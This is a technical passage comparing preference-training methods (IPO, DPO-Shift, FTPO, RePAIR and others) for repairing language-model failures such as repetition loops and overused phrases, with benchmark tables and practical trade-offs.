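In IPO, $\tau$ plays the role of beta. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The gap between the two answers in the running example has changed by 17 nats, so IPO would push them back towards each other.

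IPO still depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely together. The target also stays the same however much more likely the reference model is to write the failure than the preferred response. In the running example, that difference in log-probability is 5 nats, equal to the target, so a model that hit the target exactly would be equally likely to write either response. IPO doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall with three losses, including IPO.

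#### Weakening the rejected term

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$, normally a little below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l\big)$$

If both log-probabilities fall by $c$ nats, the quantity in brackets now shrinks by $\beta(1-f)c$. With $f = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a fall of 20 nats in both reduces it by 0.5.

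The drawback is a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Compared with a DPO step, a step with this loss changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, and the gap by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2)$. For Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive for 71% of pairs, so most chosen responses would gain probability relative to a DPO step. The second was negative for 82%, so most gaps would grow more slowly.

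Yang and colleagues then tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10:

| Factor $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Weakening the rejected term too far clearly hurt. The gains from weakening it slightly are less convincing, because Llama's score drops by 0.3 between factors of 0.9 and 0.95, which is more than its best gain over DPO. With a factor of 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, but neither model scored higher on MT-Bench than it did with DPO. In a separate comparison, a judge preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1, but it also judged how close the answers were to the reference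 answer, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

A factor above 1 is dangerous. At 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. Judging from the formula, this is probably because training can then lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

#### Flatter solutions

The logit-space method changes how training computes each update, not the loss itself. It first moves the output layer's weights a tiny distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Because the first step moves only the output layer, training takes 2% to 3% longer.

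With Pythia 2.8B, the win rate against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data rose from 56.4% to 60.5%. With Mistral 7B, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. But the method needs tuning. Only one of the three step sizes tried in the main experiments gave a higher win rate than ordinary DPO against the SFT model in dialogue.

On the refusal task, the flatter-minimum method roughly restored the starting level. Of 65 held-out prompts, Gemma-2B-IT refused 47 before training, 46 after DPO and 49 after DPO with the method. It refused 51 when half of the training pairs were filtered out by CHES score instead, and 57 when the two changes were combined. The combination is therefore more promising than the method alone, although none of these tests measured how often the model loops.

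### Training on a single token

Changing the text where a loop begins often prevents the loop. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens of the loop with other likely ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling.

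Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, train a model on preferences between single tokens. They wanted to remove stock phrases that models overuse in fiction, rather than to stop loops. When the model writes a banned phrase, their software goes back to the phrase's first token and picks a different one. Each replacement becomes a training example in which the prompt is the text before the phrase, the rejected response is the phrase's first token, and the chosen responses are several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones include "Nadia" and "Freya".

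The method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), compares logits directly. If $g_c$ is the chosen token $c$'s logit minus the rejected token's, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_c w_c\log(1+e^{k-g_c})}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\frac{k-g_c}{k}\Big)\Big).$$

Once a chosen token leads by $k$, which is 2 by default, its weight is zero and the push stops. The loss also penalises large changes in the chosen and rejected logits, and any change in the other logits. This last penalty works against the squeezing effect. In the earlier example, a push against "Sydney" also shifted probability from the end-of-sequence token to "The". If the logits of those two tokens stay fixed, the ratio between their probabilities also stays fixed.

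Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with FTPO and with DPO to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. Language models judged the writing:

| Model | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
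| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

In a further experiment, they trained models with each method to progressively higher ranking accuracy. This is the share of token comparisons in which the model ranks the chosen token above the rejected one. FTPO reached nearly 100% with little damage, while the writing of models trained with DPO got much worse beyond about 40%. The 40% figure is not a safe limit for ordinary DPO, because these DPO runs also used single tokens, with one chosen token per example. Raising DPO's beta to 1 kept the loss of quality below 1% but removed only 75% of the banned phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO.

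FTPO avoids damage more because of its limits than because it trains on single tokens. When Paech and colleagues raised $k$ to 16, the writing score fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Without the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits, the score was 39.7, and even the chosen tokens' logits fell. A much stronger penalty preserved quality but removed only 56% of the banned phrases. Llama 3.3 70B was so easily damaged that they trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the banned phrases.

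#### Applying the method to loops

*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (Paech, Liquid AI, July 2026) applies FTPO to reasoning models that repeat themselves until they run out of space. The software finds a passage that occurs at least four times in a row and marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected. It then collects up to 20 likely alternatives to that token.

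Liquid AI reports that looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in looping. The drops are large, but Liquid AI was testing its own method, without a DPO run for comparison.

Common tokens such as "the", "So" and "Wait" started many of the loops. The company reduced their share of the training examples, because suppressing them too strongly harmed reasoning. It also stopped training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in just 35% of examples, because training for longer tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Training to near-100% accuracy, which was safe for stock phrases, may therefore not be safe for other repairs. For the LFM model, collecting 20,000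 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another one to two hours on one GPU.

#### A comparison with DPO on the same loops

Lee and colleagues tested their own method, RePAIR, against DPO. They had removed a quarter of the width of Llama 3.1 8B to make it smaller, which made it repeat itself more. For each pair, the smaller model's loop was the rejected response. The original model continued from just before the loop to supply the chosen one. RePAIR's loss is

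$$\max\big(0,\; M+\ell_w-\ell_l\big),$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average negative log-likelihoods per token of the chosen and rejected continuations. The push stops when they differ by $M$.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Repeated six-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.7% | 6.6% | 23.1 |
| DPO | 6.5% | 3.5% | 23.3 |
| RePAIR | 5.5% | 3.0% | 23.7 |

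RePAIR reduced repetition more than DPO did, at slightly higher perplexity, but DPO achieved about three quarters of RePAIR's reduction in four-token repeats. Lee and colleagues attribute RePAIR's advantage to token-level guidance at the start of the loop. However, RePAIR also scores the whole continuation, and a shared opening would cancel out of the DPO update. The advantage could equally come from averaging over tokens, the fixed stopping point or the supervised loss used with RePAIR.

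### Which pairs to keep

When choosing training pairs, a developer can check whether only one response contains the failure and how much text the two responses share after they first differ. These checks mostly resolve an apparent conflict between two methods. Minimal edits isolate what the model should learn, because the two responses differ only in the failure, but CHES filtering discards pairs whose responses the model represents as too similar.

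A model learns nothing useful from some pairs of similar responses. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both responses were "Female.", so the DPO update is zero. In another, both responses say that Dan took a coke from a cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. In Razin and colleagues' data, the equivalent was a pair of refusals. A developer can safely discard such pairs from a repair dataset, even if their wording differs.

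Pairs such as "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney" are also very similar, but the word that differs is exactly what the model should learn. The risk in such pairs comes from long shared endings, since shared openings cancel out in the loss. One solution is to leave shared tokens out of the loss, which worked in Lai and colleagues' therapy models. Another is to cut both responses off soon after the correction, without adding an end-of-sequence token, because that token would teach the model to stop there. FTPO cuts the most, ending the example at the first token that differs.

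Lee and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Both responses in a pair start from the same text just before the failure, and a healthier model writes its own continuation instead of editing the failed one. The two responses therefore differ clearly and don't share a long copied ending. About 4,000 such pairs reduced repetition as much as the full set of 12,000.

Generating fresh pairs for each round of training helps because fixing one failure can expose others. Liquid AI found that after one round, different tokens sometimes started loops elsewhere, and that a second round on these new loops reduced the rate of looping further. The old training set would contain no examples of the new loops. Each round requires new generation and testing, which takes more work than changing a setting, but the testing also shows whether the previous round worked.

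### What the rejected response contributes

Many of these remedies weaken the push against the rejected response, so it is worth knowing what that push achieves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined the two halves of the DPO loss separately. They trained a model to the end, recorded its answers to held-out prompts and then went back to earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint they computed

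$$\delta = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} \big\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the final model's answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}$ is one half of the DPO loss. A positive value means that this half was moving the model towards the answers it would eventually give.

On prompts like the training data, the chosen half did most to move the model towards its final answers. On a related but different set of prompts, the chosen half moved the model towards those answers early in training, and the rejected half did so later. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B both showed the late effect of the rejected half.

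Removing the rejected half of the update early in training, when it pushed the model away from the final answers, lowered the win rate. So did removing the chosen half later, when that half pushed the model away from those answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other. A developer who drops the rejected half early to prevent damage may therefore lose quality, and one who drops it later may lose some of the generalisation to new prompts that a repair needs.

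Shifting weight gradually from the chosen half to the rejected one gave higher average win rates than ordinary DPO in all the models tested. DPO-Shift offers a weak parallel. Qwen 2 7B got its best score, 7.04, when $f$ rose from 0.95 to 1 during training, but Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing from the same schedule. Pushing harder against rejected responses late in training could also worsen the squeezing effect, so win rates alone are not enough to recommend this shift for repair.

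Removing the rejected half entirely leaves weighted SFT, and more SFT did little for Li and colleagues' looping speech recogniser.

### Choosing a remedy or another method

The table matches each problem to the change that seems most worth trying first:

| Problem | First change to try | Evidence in generated text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers, such as facts or transcripts, become less likely and less accurate | Supervised term | Far fewer degenerate samples with a collapse-prone loss; less clear with DPO | One more setting, and possibly a weaker repair |
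| Answers get worse as training continues | Lower learning rate and earlier stopping | Refusals of training prompts fell to 77.0% instead of 54.8% | More checkpoints to test |
| Repetition appears after training on lightly edited pairs | Leave shared tokens out of the loss | Repetition rate of 0.45% instead of 4.13% | A small change to the code |
| Loops start at identifiable tokens | FTPO | Looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4%, according to Liquid AI | Special software and many sampled loops |
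| The model collapses under a per-token loss | Ordinary DPO | 1% to 3% degenerate samples instead of 99% | Loss of any benefit from the other loss |

Controlling the hidden-state shift is worth its extra complexity mainly when the developer has to keep such a per-token loss.

SFT is sometimes a better choice than DPO. It is the natural first step when the model almost never begins the right kind of answer, as with Manacá's refusals. Lv and colleagues make a related theoretical argument that preference training only amplifies abilities the starting model already has. Their proof concerns answers with a probability of zero, which the softmax never assigns, but in practice an answer that appears once in a million samples is just as unavailable for on-policy pairs. SFT is also safer when the model's confidence matters, since it left Qwen3-4B much better calibrated than DPO did.

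Once the model produces both good and bad answers to the same prompts, DPO can train on the difference between them. It is most useful when the failure is stable and easy to recognise and a short training run is enough.

Online reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so it suits failures that change during training, as long as a program or a reliable reward model can judge each answer. Wang and colleagues found that in PPO and the similar algorithm GRPO, the push against low-scoring answers kept offsetting the pull towards the model's eventual answers. They suggest that this helps the model keep exploring alternatives. The disadvantages are the computation needed to keep generating answers and the need for a carefully calibrated reward, which is why Liquid AI preferred a targeted method for fixing loops. If reinforcement learning is already planned, a separate DPO repair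 may be unnecessary, as NVIDIA's researchers decided for Nemotron 3 Nano.

When a failure has a fixed form, the developer can also block it during generation without changing the weights. Paech and colleagues' backtracking software removed every banned phrase without lowering writing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. For a busy service with a long list, training is probably cheaper.
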